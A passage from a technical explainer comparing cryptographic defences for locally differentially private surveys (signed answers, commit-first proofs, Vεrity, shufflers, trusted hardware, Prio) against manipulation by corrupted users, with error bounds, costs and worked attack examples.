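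The table shows how the worst error in the estimated number of people who answer yes depends on the protection, according to the bounds of Bell-Clark and colleagues. The last two columns apply these bounds to a million users, 10,000 of them corrupted. They leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. A "checked" answer is one that a third party has confirmed, and m₁ is the number of corrupted users whose checked answer is yes.

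| Answer checked | Noise proven fair | Device sees the noise | Error bound | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | m(1 + 1/ε) + √n/ε | 120,000 | 20,000 |
| Yes | No | Yes | m(1 + 1/ε) + √n/ε | 120,000 | 20,000 |
| No | Yes | Yes | m(1 + 1/ε) + √n/ε | 120,000 | 20,000 |
| No | Yes | No | m + √n/ε | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | √n/ε | 10,000 | 900 |
| Yes, but users may drop out | Yes | Yes | m(1 + 1/ε) + √n/ε, very rarely | up to 120,000 | up to 20,000 |
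| Yes, but users may drop out | Yes | No | m₁ + √n/ε | up to 20,000 | up to 11,000 |

Without any privacy, false answers would cause an error of m, and checking the answers would reduce it to zero. Under local privacy, checking the answer doesn't help if the device can send any report it likes, and proving that the noise was added honestly doesn't help if the device can see the noise and still choose its answer. Hiding the noise from the device removes the factor of 1/ε from the error, leaving the error that false answers would cause without privacy. If the answer is checked and the noise is proven, only the error from honest noise remains, and hiding the noise doesn't help further unless users can drop out.

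If users can see the noise and drop out, the full error occurs only if every corrupted device happens to draw the report the attacker wants. Bell-Clark and colleagues put the probability at

(e^ε/(1 + e^ε))^m₁ × (1/(1 + e^ε))^(m − m₁).

For ten corrupted users, five of whose true answer is yes, this probability is about 0.1% at ε = 0.1, and for 10,000 users it is practically zero. This case is less safe than the small probability suggests, because an attacker can do well with only half of the reports.

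### Letting someone else sign the answer

One solution is for a third party to confirm the answer before the device learns the noise. Bontekoe and colleagues assume that the raw data come from a part of the device that the attacker doesn't control, such as a smart meter's sensor chip or the part of a phone's operating system that reads the GPS. This component signs each reading together with the time. The app then adds the noise and proves that it started from a reading with a valid, recent signature and used random numbers to which both sides contributed.

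Their simplest scheme takes the client about 0.6 seconds per report but requires a new exchange of random numbers each time. In the second, the client and server exchange random numbers once and expand them to cover many reports, which raises the client's time to about 1.1 seconds. The third takes about 1.8 seconds and also works with a shuffler, an intermediary that mixes up the messages so that the server can't tell who sent which. The server spends 5 to 7 milliseconds per client in all three. The schemes support any randomiser that can run on a fixed number of random bits, and the researchers tested them with kRR on smart-meter readings and GPS locations.

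The security depends on the signing component. An owner who breaks into their phone's operating system can sign anything. Even an intact sensor only reports what it measured, so somebody could warm a thermometer by hand and get a valid signature for the reading.

Bell-Clark and colleagues' version of this approach, Vεrity-Auth, relies on an outside organisation that already knows the answer. A hospital knows who tested positive for an infection, and a government knows who is over 18. The user's report combines this bit with something the organisation doesn't know, such as the user's region in a health app, and the protocol hides the link between the two. The device works through four steps:

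1. It picks a secret key and sends the server a commitment to it.
2. It asks the organisation to sign a disguised message that contains commitments to the answer, the key and the other data. The organisation checks the answer against its records, adds a random number of its own and signs.
3. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature that nobody can link to the request. It adds a value derived from the organisation's random number to its key. The sum, K, determines the coin tosses.
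4. It sends the noisy bit with the signature and a proof that it followed the rules.

The coin tosses are based on the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by a prime, which keeps the proofs short. Only about half of the possible remainders appear, in a pattern that looks random. With the prime 7, squares leave the remainders 1, 2 and 4, but never 3, 5 or 6. Toss number j is 1 if K + j is one of the remainders that squares leave. With K = 3, the first toss is 1 because 4 is one of these remainders, and the second is 0 because 5 is not.

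To prove the first toss, the device shows that it knows a square root, here 2. The second toss gave a non-square, 5, so the device multiplies it by an agreed non-square, 3, because the product of two non-squares is a square. The product, 15, leaves 1 when divided by 7, and the device proves that it knows a square root of 1. The real protocol uses a 120-bit prime instead of 7.

With three tosses (ε of about 2), the device takes 8.4 milliseconds to produce a proof of about 1.2 kilobytes. The server takes 3.5 milliseconds to check the proof and the signature, and the organisation takes about 2 milliseconds to sign. The main figures come from a server processor, not a phone. Bontekoe and colleagues' protocol is about a hundred times slower on this measure, but it supports many more randomisers.

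Signing only the answer isn't enough, because corrupted users might trade signed answers. Suppose one user's answer is no and the noise leaves it unchanged, while another's is yes and the noise flips it. Both would report no, but if they swapped their signed answers after seeing the noise, both would report yes. The signature therefore also covers the secret key, which ties the answer to the noise.

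The organisation must also avoid signing repeatedly for the same person, since each signature uses fresh coin tosses. If it allowed three attempts at ε = 1.1, an attacker could raise the chance of a flip from 25% to 58%. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest storing each signature and returning the same one to anyone who asks again.

### Hiding the noise from the device

Most surveys ask about things that no third party can confirm. For these, Bell-Clark and colleagues propose Vεrity, in which the device never sees its own noise. Vεrity uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The device and the server each hold a share of the decryption key, so neither can decrypt anything alone.

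The server encrypts its share of the secret that determines the coin tosses and sends it to the device once, during setup. The device does the same with its own share, then encrypts its answer and calculates the noisy report from the encrypted values. The report is also encrypted, so the attacker can't adapt the answer to the noise or withhold an unfavourable report. The device partly decrypts the report with its share of the key, and the server completes the decryption.

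The server also has to check that the device did the right calculation, so it repeats the whole calculation on the same encrypted inputs. The calculation has no random steps, so an honest device's result must match the server's exactly. Proving the calculation directly would be far too slow, since a single multiplication of this kind took 433 seconds to prove in earlier work, with smaller parameters than Vεrity needs.

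This method is still extremely slow. Each report takes the device 1,424 seconds and the server 1,473. The calculation takes only about 73 seconds on each side. Most of the remaining time is spent on the device proving, and the server checking, that the device encrypted its answer properly. Before the first report, each side spends around 42 minutes on setup, which involves more than 9 gigabytes of key material. Checking a million reports one after another would take nearly 47 years.

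The device spends much less time per bit if it has many answers to report. Up to 8,192 noisy bits fit into the same calculation, which brings the time down to about 0.17 seconds per bit. This might suit a hospital reporting on thousands of patients, but one person who answered thousands of related questions would use up the privacy budget long before the calculation was full.

Vεrity also gives less protection than the bounds suggest, because its proofs are efficient only for flip probabilities of ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. A flip probability of ½ would make the report pure noise, so the strictest useful budget is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The debiasing factor there is 2, so forged reports move the result at most twice as far as lies about the input. Forgery is a serious threat at ε = 0.1, where the factor is 20, but the protocol as built does not cover that budget. Vεrity-Auth has the same restriction,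 though its proof takes only milliseconds.

### Fixing the answer before the coins exist

Sun and colleagues' alternative is much cheaper and accepts that the device will see its report. It adds one message at the start, so that a report takes three messages:

1. The device commits to its answer and its share of the random numbers, and proves that both are valid.
2. The server sends its own share of the random numbers.
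3. The device calculates the report and sends it with a proof that it used the committed values.

The first message forces the attacker to commit to an answer before the noise exists, so the attacker can't choose an answer to suit the noise. It also prevents repeated attempts, since the two shares determine exactly one valid report.

Sun and colleagues built the protocol for two randomisers that keep reports short even when the list of items is long. One of them, PI-RAPPOR, compresses RAPPOR's whole row of noisy bits into two numbers, u and v. The bit for item j is 1 if the remainder when u + vj is divided by a fixed prime is below a threshold.

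The other is Hadamard Response. The device can find its column without storing the public table of +1s and −1s. It writes the row number of its item and the column number in binary and counts the places where both have a 1. The entry is +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. For row 101 and a random column 011, the count is one, so the entry is −1. If the coin tosses require a +1, the device changes the column's last bit to get 010, which makes the count zero and the entry +1.

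The proof covers only a few such steps, so its size hardly depends on the number of items. For 3 to 4,095 items, the device needed 104 to 114 milliseconds for Hadamard Response and 233 to 248 for PI-RAPPOR. Including estimated transmission times for a slow mobile connection, the whole exchange took less than half a second. The messages total about a kilobyte.

The table compares the costs per report. The measurements come from different machines, so small differences mean little.

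| Design | Device's work | Server's work | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontekoe and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.8 s | 5 to 7 ms | Withhold reports |
| Vεrity-Auth | 13 ms, including the signature | 3.5 ms | Withhold reports |
| Vεrity | 1,424 s | 1,473 s | Lie |
| Commit first, Hadamard Response | 104 to 114 ms | 9 to 11 ms | Lie and withhold reports |
| Commit first, PI-RAPPOR | 233 to 248 ms | 14 to 16 ms | Lie and withhold reports |

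The designs also differ in how far users have to trust the server. Sun and colleagues, like Bontekoe and colleagues, assume that the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it receives. Bell-Clark and colleagues prove privacy even if the server deviates from the protocol.

### Withholding an unwelcome report

The last column lists selective dropout, in which the attacker looks at the report that a corrupted device has honestly produced and sends it only if doing so helps the attack. Ambainis and colleagues called this selective halting.

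Suppose eight corrupted devices all hold a no and ε = ln 3. On average, two of them flip their answer to yes. If all eight report, the server subtracts the two yes reports it expects by chance and correctly estimates that no one holds a yes. If the six devices that didn't flip stay silent, the server receives only two reports, both yes. It subtracts the 0.5 yes reports it expects by chance and multiplies by 2, which gives an estimate of three when the true count is zero.

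The attacker does better by lying about the devices' answers before withholding reports. If the eight devices commit to a yes, about six report yes, and withholding the other two reports makes the server count nine people. Lying without withholding gives a count of eight, and forging all the reports gives twelve.

The advantage of withholding grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.1, a thousand corrupted devices add 1,000 people to the count by lying and about 10,500 by forging their reports. If they commit to a yes and withhold every report that comes out as no, about 525 reports remain, which add about 5,500 people. The proof removes only about half of the damage. When ε is small, the noise is almost a fair coin toss, so about half of the devices draw the report the attacker wants, and the server amplifies these reports as much as forged ones.

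For long lists, the result depends on what the attacker wants. Sun and colleagues measure the total error over all items. They prove that withholding causes an error of order m√d/ε under RAPPOR, PI-RAPPOR and Hadamard Response, whereas forgery causes an error of order md/ε. Suppose there are 100 items and each column in Hadamard Response has one sign per item. If every corrupted device forges a report with the same column, their errors add up in all 100 places. In an honest report the column is random, so the number of places where it matches a given pattern differs from the number where it doesn't by only about 8. An attacker who can only withhold reports can pick a pattern and drop the half that match it in fewer places than they miss. The remaining reports push the estimates in the chosen direction by an average of only 4 places per corrupted device, compared with 100 for forgery.

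The attack's error therefore stays below the honest noise until the number of corrupted users reaches about √(nd), instead of √n for forged reports. With a million users and 4,095 items, that is roughly 64,000 instead of 1,000. In a test of this size, with ε = 1 and 100,000 corrupted users, forgery multiplied the error of PI-RAPPOR by about 122, while withholding raised it by less than a fifth. For Hadamard Response, forgery multiplied the error by about 125 and withholding raised it by less than a third. The benefit shrinks when there are few items. With three items and only 1% of users corrupted, withholding roughly quadrupled the error.

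A proof of honest noise adds almost nothing to the one-bit protocol of Cheu and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues call HST. The protocol's public row of signs already limits a forger to about 8 places in 100, and with a proof an attacker could still gain 4 by withholding reports. HST achieves an error of order m√d/ε without cryptography, and adding a proof doesn't change that order.

HST is therefore the natural alternative to these proofs. Across the settings tested at ε = 1, its error under forgery was 1.13 to 2.71 times that of verified PI-RAPPOR under withholding, and 1.03 to 2.58 times that of verified Hadamard Response. HST's messages are also shorter. Its main drawback is that the server has to add up a full row for every user, which takes about four billion additions for a million users and 4,095 items. A single processor can do this in seconds, so a company with a list of this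 length could get most of the protection by switching to HST. The proofs make more sense for much longer lists, or where a factor of two in error matters.

The factor of √d hardly affects an attacker who wants to promote one item. The table gives the number of holders the server counts per corrupted account, calculated from each randomiser's p and q. An account that lies about its item but runs the randomiser honestly always counts as one holder.

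| Protocol | Forged, e^ε = 3 | Lie and withhold, e^ε = 3 | Forged, ε = 0.1 | Lie and withhold, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 1.5 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| kRR, 100 items | 50 | 1.5 | 942 | 10 |
| OUE | 3 | 1.5 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Hadamard Response or HST | 2 | 1.5 | 20 | 10.5 |

A proof that lets clients withhold reports greatly reduces the attacker's gain under kRR, because an honest kRR report rarely contains the item the attacker claimed. In the other protocols, it cuts the gain by at most about half. The remaining gain of 10.5 equals that of the previous section's undetectable reports at ε = 0.1.

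Withholding does leave one trace in a commit-first protocol, because the server knows which devices sent a commitment and never finished. If 10% of the users are corrupted and withhold half of their reports, about 5% of all commitments are never followed by a report. A company could compare this share with its usual rate of lost connections. Ambainis and colleagues made a similar suggestion, which was to switch protocols when too many respondents broke off. An attacker could avoid notice by withholding fewer reports, but would gain less.

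### False answers and fake accounts

A proof of honest noise doesn't show that the answer was true. Sun and colleagues calculate the error by comparing the estimate with the answers users committed to, so lies don't count as errors. Vεrity's bound includes lies as the term m. Only signed answers prevent lying, and even in Vεrity-Auth the signature confirms just one bit. The user can choose the data that go with it, as long as the choice comes before the noise, so a thousand people who really did test positive could all claim to live in the same town.

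Proofs also do little against fake accounts. An attacker can run the honest program for each account, commit to the item they want to promote and produce a valid proof. Each proof for Hadamard Response takes about 0.11 seconds on a server like the one in the tests, so the attacker could prepare proofs for 50,000 fake accounts in about an hour and a half.

Signed answers can limit fake accounts if the signer knows which users are real. Bontekoe and colleagues' server accepts only signing keys that it recognises, one for each genuine device. In Vεrity-Auth, the organisation that signs the answers has to detect when several accounts belong to one person. The protocol can't stop an organisation that colludes with a user from signing more than one answer for that user.

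## Taking the noise away from the device

With server-side checks and device-side proofs, the device still adds the noise. Cheu and colleagues suggested two ways to limit manipulation. A company can enforce use of the randomiser, for instance through software attestation, which checks that the phone is running the genuine app. Or it can use cryptography, such as multiparty computation or shuffling, to imitate central differential privacy without giving any one party everyone's data.

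Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest already let a server check that a request comes from a genuine app. With attestation, users still don't have to trust the server, which is the main advantage of local privacy. But an owner who gets around the phone's check can forge reports, and a genuine app will randomise false data if the owner supplies it.

The cryptographic approach can go further by removing the noise from the device. An attacker then has no randomiser to tamper with and can only lie about the data, which shifts the result by about β. Somebody else has to add the noise, and the user has to trust them to do it.

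### Shuffling reports that are already noisy

In the ordinary shuffle model, each device randomises its value, encrypts the report with the server's key and sends it to a shuffler, which mixes the reports but cannot read them. A report mixed with many others reveals less about its sender, so each device needs much less noise. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* quotes a theorem that gives 602,156 devices randomising at ε = 7.5 a guarantee of ε = 1 against the server, with a failure probability δ of 10⁻¹².

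The devices can't leave out the noise altogether. *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2025) gives the example of a user aged 115, whom the server could recognise in any shuffled list of true ages. Honest devices therefore still run a randomiser, which a corrupted device can bypass.

The table shows the total gains from this for an attacker who controls 10% of the accounts and promotes ten of 915 cities in a census survey of 602,156 honest users. The figures are calculated from the published formulas, without the small correction for people who already live in those cities.

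| ε | OUE, no shuffler | OUE, then shuffled | Several messages per user, shuffled | No noise on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.0 | 2.06 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Shuffling removes most of the gain's growth at small ε because the devices add little noise. It doesn't remove the advantage from OUE's format, where one row can support all ten cities and each forged 1 counts at least double. The protection also depends on the number of users. With only 10,000 users and ε = 0.1, the gain under shuffled OUE would be about 5.6.

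The fourth column covers a protocol by Balcer and Cheu. Each device sends its true item and also, for every item on the list, a dummy message with probability q. At ε = 0.2, q is about 0.76, so an honest device leaves out roughly a quarter of the dummies. A corrupted device always sends the dummies for its ten targets, which adds 0.24 of a holder to each target. Each honest user has to send hundreds of messages under this protocol.

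Corrupted users can also weaken other people's privacy by telling the server what they sent, which leaves fewer reports for the others to hide among. Murakami and colleagues calculate that if 10% of 600,000 users do so, the guarantee can weaken from ε = 1 to ε = 7.2. That jump seems to come from their theorem, which stops applying just below 600,000 users and leaves only the guarantee from the devices' own privacy budget. The newer theorem used above gives an ε of only about 1.02 for the same devices after the 10% have revealed their reports.

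### Letting the shuffler add the noise

Murakami and colleagues move all the noise to the shuffler. Devices encrypt their true values with the server's key. The shuffler keeps each encrypted value with probability γ and discards the rest, adds a random number of dummy values for every item, and mixes everything. It needs only the public key to encrypt dummies, so it never learns anyone's value. The server decrypts the list, counts each item and calculates

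estimated share = (count − average number of dummies per item) / (γn).

In their small example, five users hold the items 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2. The shuffler happens to keep 1, 1 and 3, and adds two dummies for item 1 and one each for items 2 and 3. The server then counts four of item 1, one of item 2 and two of item 3. It can't tell which items are dummies, so the effect is the same as adding noise to each total.

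A fake account can only submit an item from the list, because the server would ignore anything else. The shuffler treats the false value like any other, and the estimate is correct on average for the values that people submitted. If every fake account names a target, the total gain is

β(1 − f_T),

which is exactly the gain from input tampering, with no ε in it.

The server still multiplies each surviving value by a debiasing factor, 1/γ. In one version of the protocol, γ is 1 − e^(−ε/2), so the factor is about 20 at ε = 0.1. But the shuffler also discards 95% of the fake accounts' values, and the attacker can't choose which ones survive. In plain local privacy, every forged report reaches the server and is multiplied by the debiasing factor.

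The estimates are also far more accurate. In the census example at ε = 1, a version that keeps every value (γ = 1) needs about 54 dummies per city. Its estimated count for a city where nobody lives has a standard deviation of about 2.8 users, compared with about 1,490 under plain OUE.

### A shuffler inside trusted hardware

This design fails if the shuffler leaks the unshuffled values to the server or leaves out the dummies. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore runs the shuffler inside a trusted execution environment, in this case Intel's SGX. This is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware also signs a statement of which program it is running, and a user's device can check this attestation before it opens an encrypted connection and sends the true value. This reverses the attestation described earlier,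 which showed the server that the user's program was genuine.

The owner can still watch which memory the program uses and which instructions it executes. In the example above, a straightforward program would write two dummies for item 1 and one for each of the other items. An owner who saw this could subtract these dummies from the counts of four, one and two and recover the sampled values exactly.

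To prevent this, the program reserves a fixed number of slots for each item and fills the unused ones with placeholders. It does the same for discarded values, then shuffles everything with an algorithm whose memory use doesn't depend on the data. The server throws the placeholders away. A faster version lets the number of slots vary at random, which roughly halves it. This version reveals slightly more to the machine's owner than to the public (for example, ε = 1 for the owner and 0.1 for the public).

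Extrapolating from smaller runs, the researchers estimate that handling 100 million users and 100 million items would take 16 hours with the fixed-slot version and 8 hours with the faster one. They estimate that building an ordinary table of counts inside the hardware would take about 270 days, because the program would have to access every counter for every user to hide which one it changed.

The guarantee assumes that nobody can extract the hardware's keys. It also doesn't cover attacks that time the program, which the researchers say a constant running time would prevent. The technique that replaced local noise in Gboard also relies on trusted hardware.

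### When users flood the shuffler

Some shuffle protocols let devices send a varying number of messages, which gives attackers another way to distort the result. In one protocol for yes-or-no questions, a device with a yes sends +1, and every device occasionally adds random +1 and −1 messages as noise. The server adds up the messages, and the error stays near 1/ε however many people take part. But the messages are anonymous, so if one corrupted device sends 100,000 extra +1s, the server can't trace them to a single sender.

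Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP*, fix this by running the protocol many times on overlapping groups. They divide the users into small groups, then repeatedly merge the groups in pairs until one group contains everybody. Each group has its own shuffler and a secret identifier, so that outsiders can't send messages to it.

Suppose 1,024 users form eight groups of 128, and 300 users answer yes. A corrupted device sends 500 extra +1s to the shuffler for the whole population, which brings the total to about 800. The totals for the two halves of the population still add up to about 300. The difference is too large to be noise, so the server discards the 800 and uses the sum of the halves. If the device also sends extra +1s for its group of 128, that group's total may reach 540, which is impossible for 128 users. The server then counts the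 group as zero, which loses the honest answers in that group but no others.

The method needs a public upper bound on the number of corrupted users. Corrupted devices may leave out their noise, so honest devices add extra to compensate, and every group must have more honest members than corrupted ones. The standard group size for n users is ln n × ln(1/δ). For a million users and δ = 10⁻¹², that is about 380, which allows at most about 190 corrupted users.

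Without an attack, the error grows by only a constant factor. With k corrupted users, the guaranteed limit on the error for a yes-or-no question is of the order of

k × (ln n)² × ln(n/η)/ε + k × ln n × ln(1/δ),

where η is the probability that the limit fails. A single corrupted user could therefore cause an error in the hundreds or thousands. In plain randomised response with a million users at ε = 1, the honest noise has a standard deviation of about 960, and a forged report adds only 1.6 people. The limit is a worst case with its constants left out, so typical damage may be much smaller. On the guarantee alone, though, the repaired protocol is hardly safer than the local one.

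With a higher upper bound on the number of corrupted users, the groups must be twice as large as that bound, and one attacker per group can spoil them all. With about 700 corrupted users among a million, there are about 700 groups of 1,400 people, so the guarantee provides no protection. Each device must also send a number of messages that grows with ln n instead of little more than one, and the standard group size for a million users requires about 5,200 shufflers.

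Wang and colleagues don't try to stop users from lying about their answers, since each lie shifts the count by only one person. They also reject using a trial run to find attackers, because an attacker could behave well until the real run.

Flooding is easier to stop when every device sends the same number of messages. Cheu and Zhilyaev's counting protocol uses blind signatures, which a signer issues without seeing the message, so the server can reject anything unsigned. But each message is a row of bits, and Murakami and colleagues show that a corrupted device can still set every target's bit to 1. With ten targets, the total gain is at least about ten times β.

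### Splitting each value between servers

Secure aggregation works without a shuffler or special hardware. Each device splits its value into random shares and sends one to each of several servers. With two servers and arithmetic modulo 101, for example, a device could send a 1 by sending 37 to one server and 65 to the other, because 37 + 65 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101. Each share alone is a random number. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the servers' sums are then added to give the total of the devices' values.

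The servers can't see the values, so a corrupted device could send shares that add up to 50 and count as fifty people. Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced in 2017, prevents this with a proof that is also split into shares. A user's item becomes a row of numbers with a single 1, and the servers must confirm that every entry b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0 and that the row adds up to 1. They can check the sum directly from their shares. For the entries, the device works as follows:

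1. It finds a polynomial f that takes the value of each entry at the points 1 to d, and a polynomial g that takes the same values minus one.
2. It sends the servers shares of the product h = f × g. In a valid row, h is zero at all d points.
3. The servers pick a random point and check together that h equals f × g there, without revealing any of the three values. They also check that h is zero at the d points.

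A false h can agree with the true product at most at 2d points. With 1,000 items and arithmetic modulo a 64-bit prime, it passes the random check less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

These checks reject a row with ones for ten cities, a 2 in place of a 1, or a negative number. They accept any row with a single 1, whether or not the user holds that item. The attacker's gain is therefore β(1 − f_T) again, and fake accounts pass as easily as real ones. For numerical data, the accepted range limits how far a false value can shift the result. A survey that accepts ages from 0 to 127 rejects a report of 10,000, but if 1% of the participants claim to be 127, an average age of 40 rises by almost a year.

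Later systems use the same approach for other tasks. Poplar finds popular strings without an entry for every possible string, and other protocols check that the length of a model update in federated learning is within a limit. Without noise on the device, that limit can be tighter, at about 20 instead of 60 in the earlier ResNet-18 example. However, the server can no longer use filters such as Multi-Krum.

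Prio computes exact totals, which can reveal something about individuals, so the servers have to add noise to make the totals differentially private. If each server adds enough noise on its own, the privacy guarantee holds as long as one server is honest.

### Whom the user has to trust

| Design | Condition for the privacy guarantee | What a corrupted device can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain local privacy | The user's own device works properly | Forge reports |
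| Noise on the device, then a shuffler | The shuffler and the server don't collude, and enough other users add noise | Forge reports, and in some protocols flood the shuffler |
| Noise from a separate shuffler | The shuffler and the server don't collude | Lie |
| Noise from trusted hardware | The hardware keeps its secrets, and somebody has checked the program | Lie |
| Shares split between servers | At least one server is honest | Lie within the permitted range |

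If the shuffler and the server collude in the ordinary shuffle model, the user's data still has the noise added on the device. In the example with ε = 7.5, that noise gives little protection, because it allows odds of about 1,800 to one. In designs that add no noise on the device, the same collusion exposes the true value.

An ordinary user can't see whether two companies secretly share data. Attestation gives evidence of which program is running, but it is useful only if experts can inspect that program and the manufacturer's keys are safe. Accuracy can also depend on trust. Prio's proofs stop dishonest devices from sending malformed values, but a dishonest server can still change the total, as can a separate shuffler that adds too many dummies.
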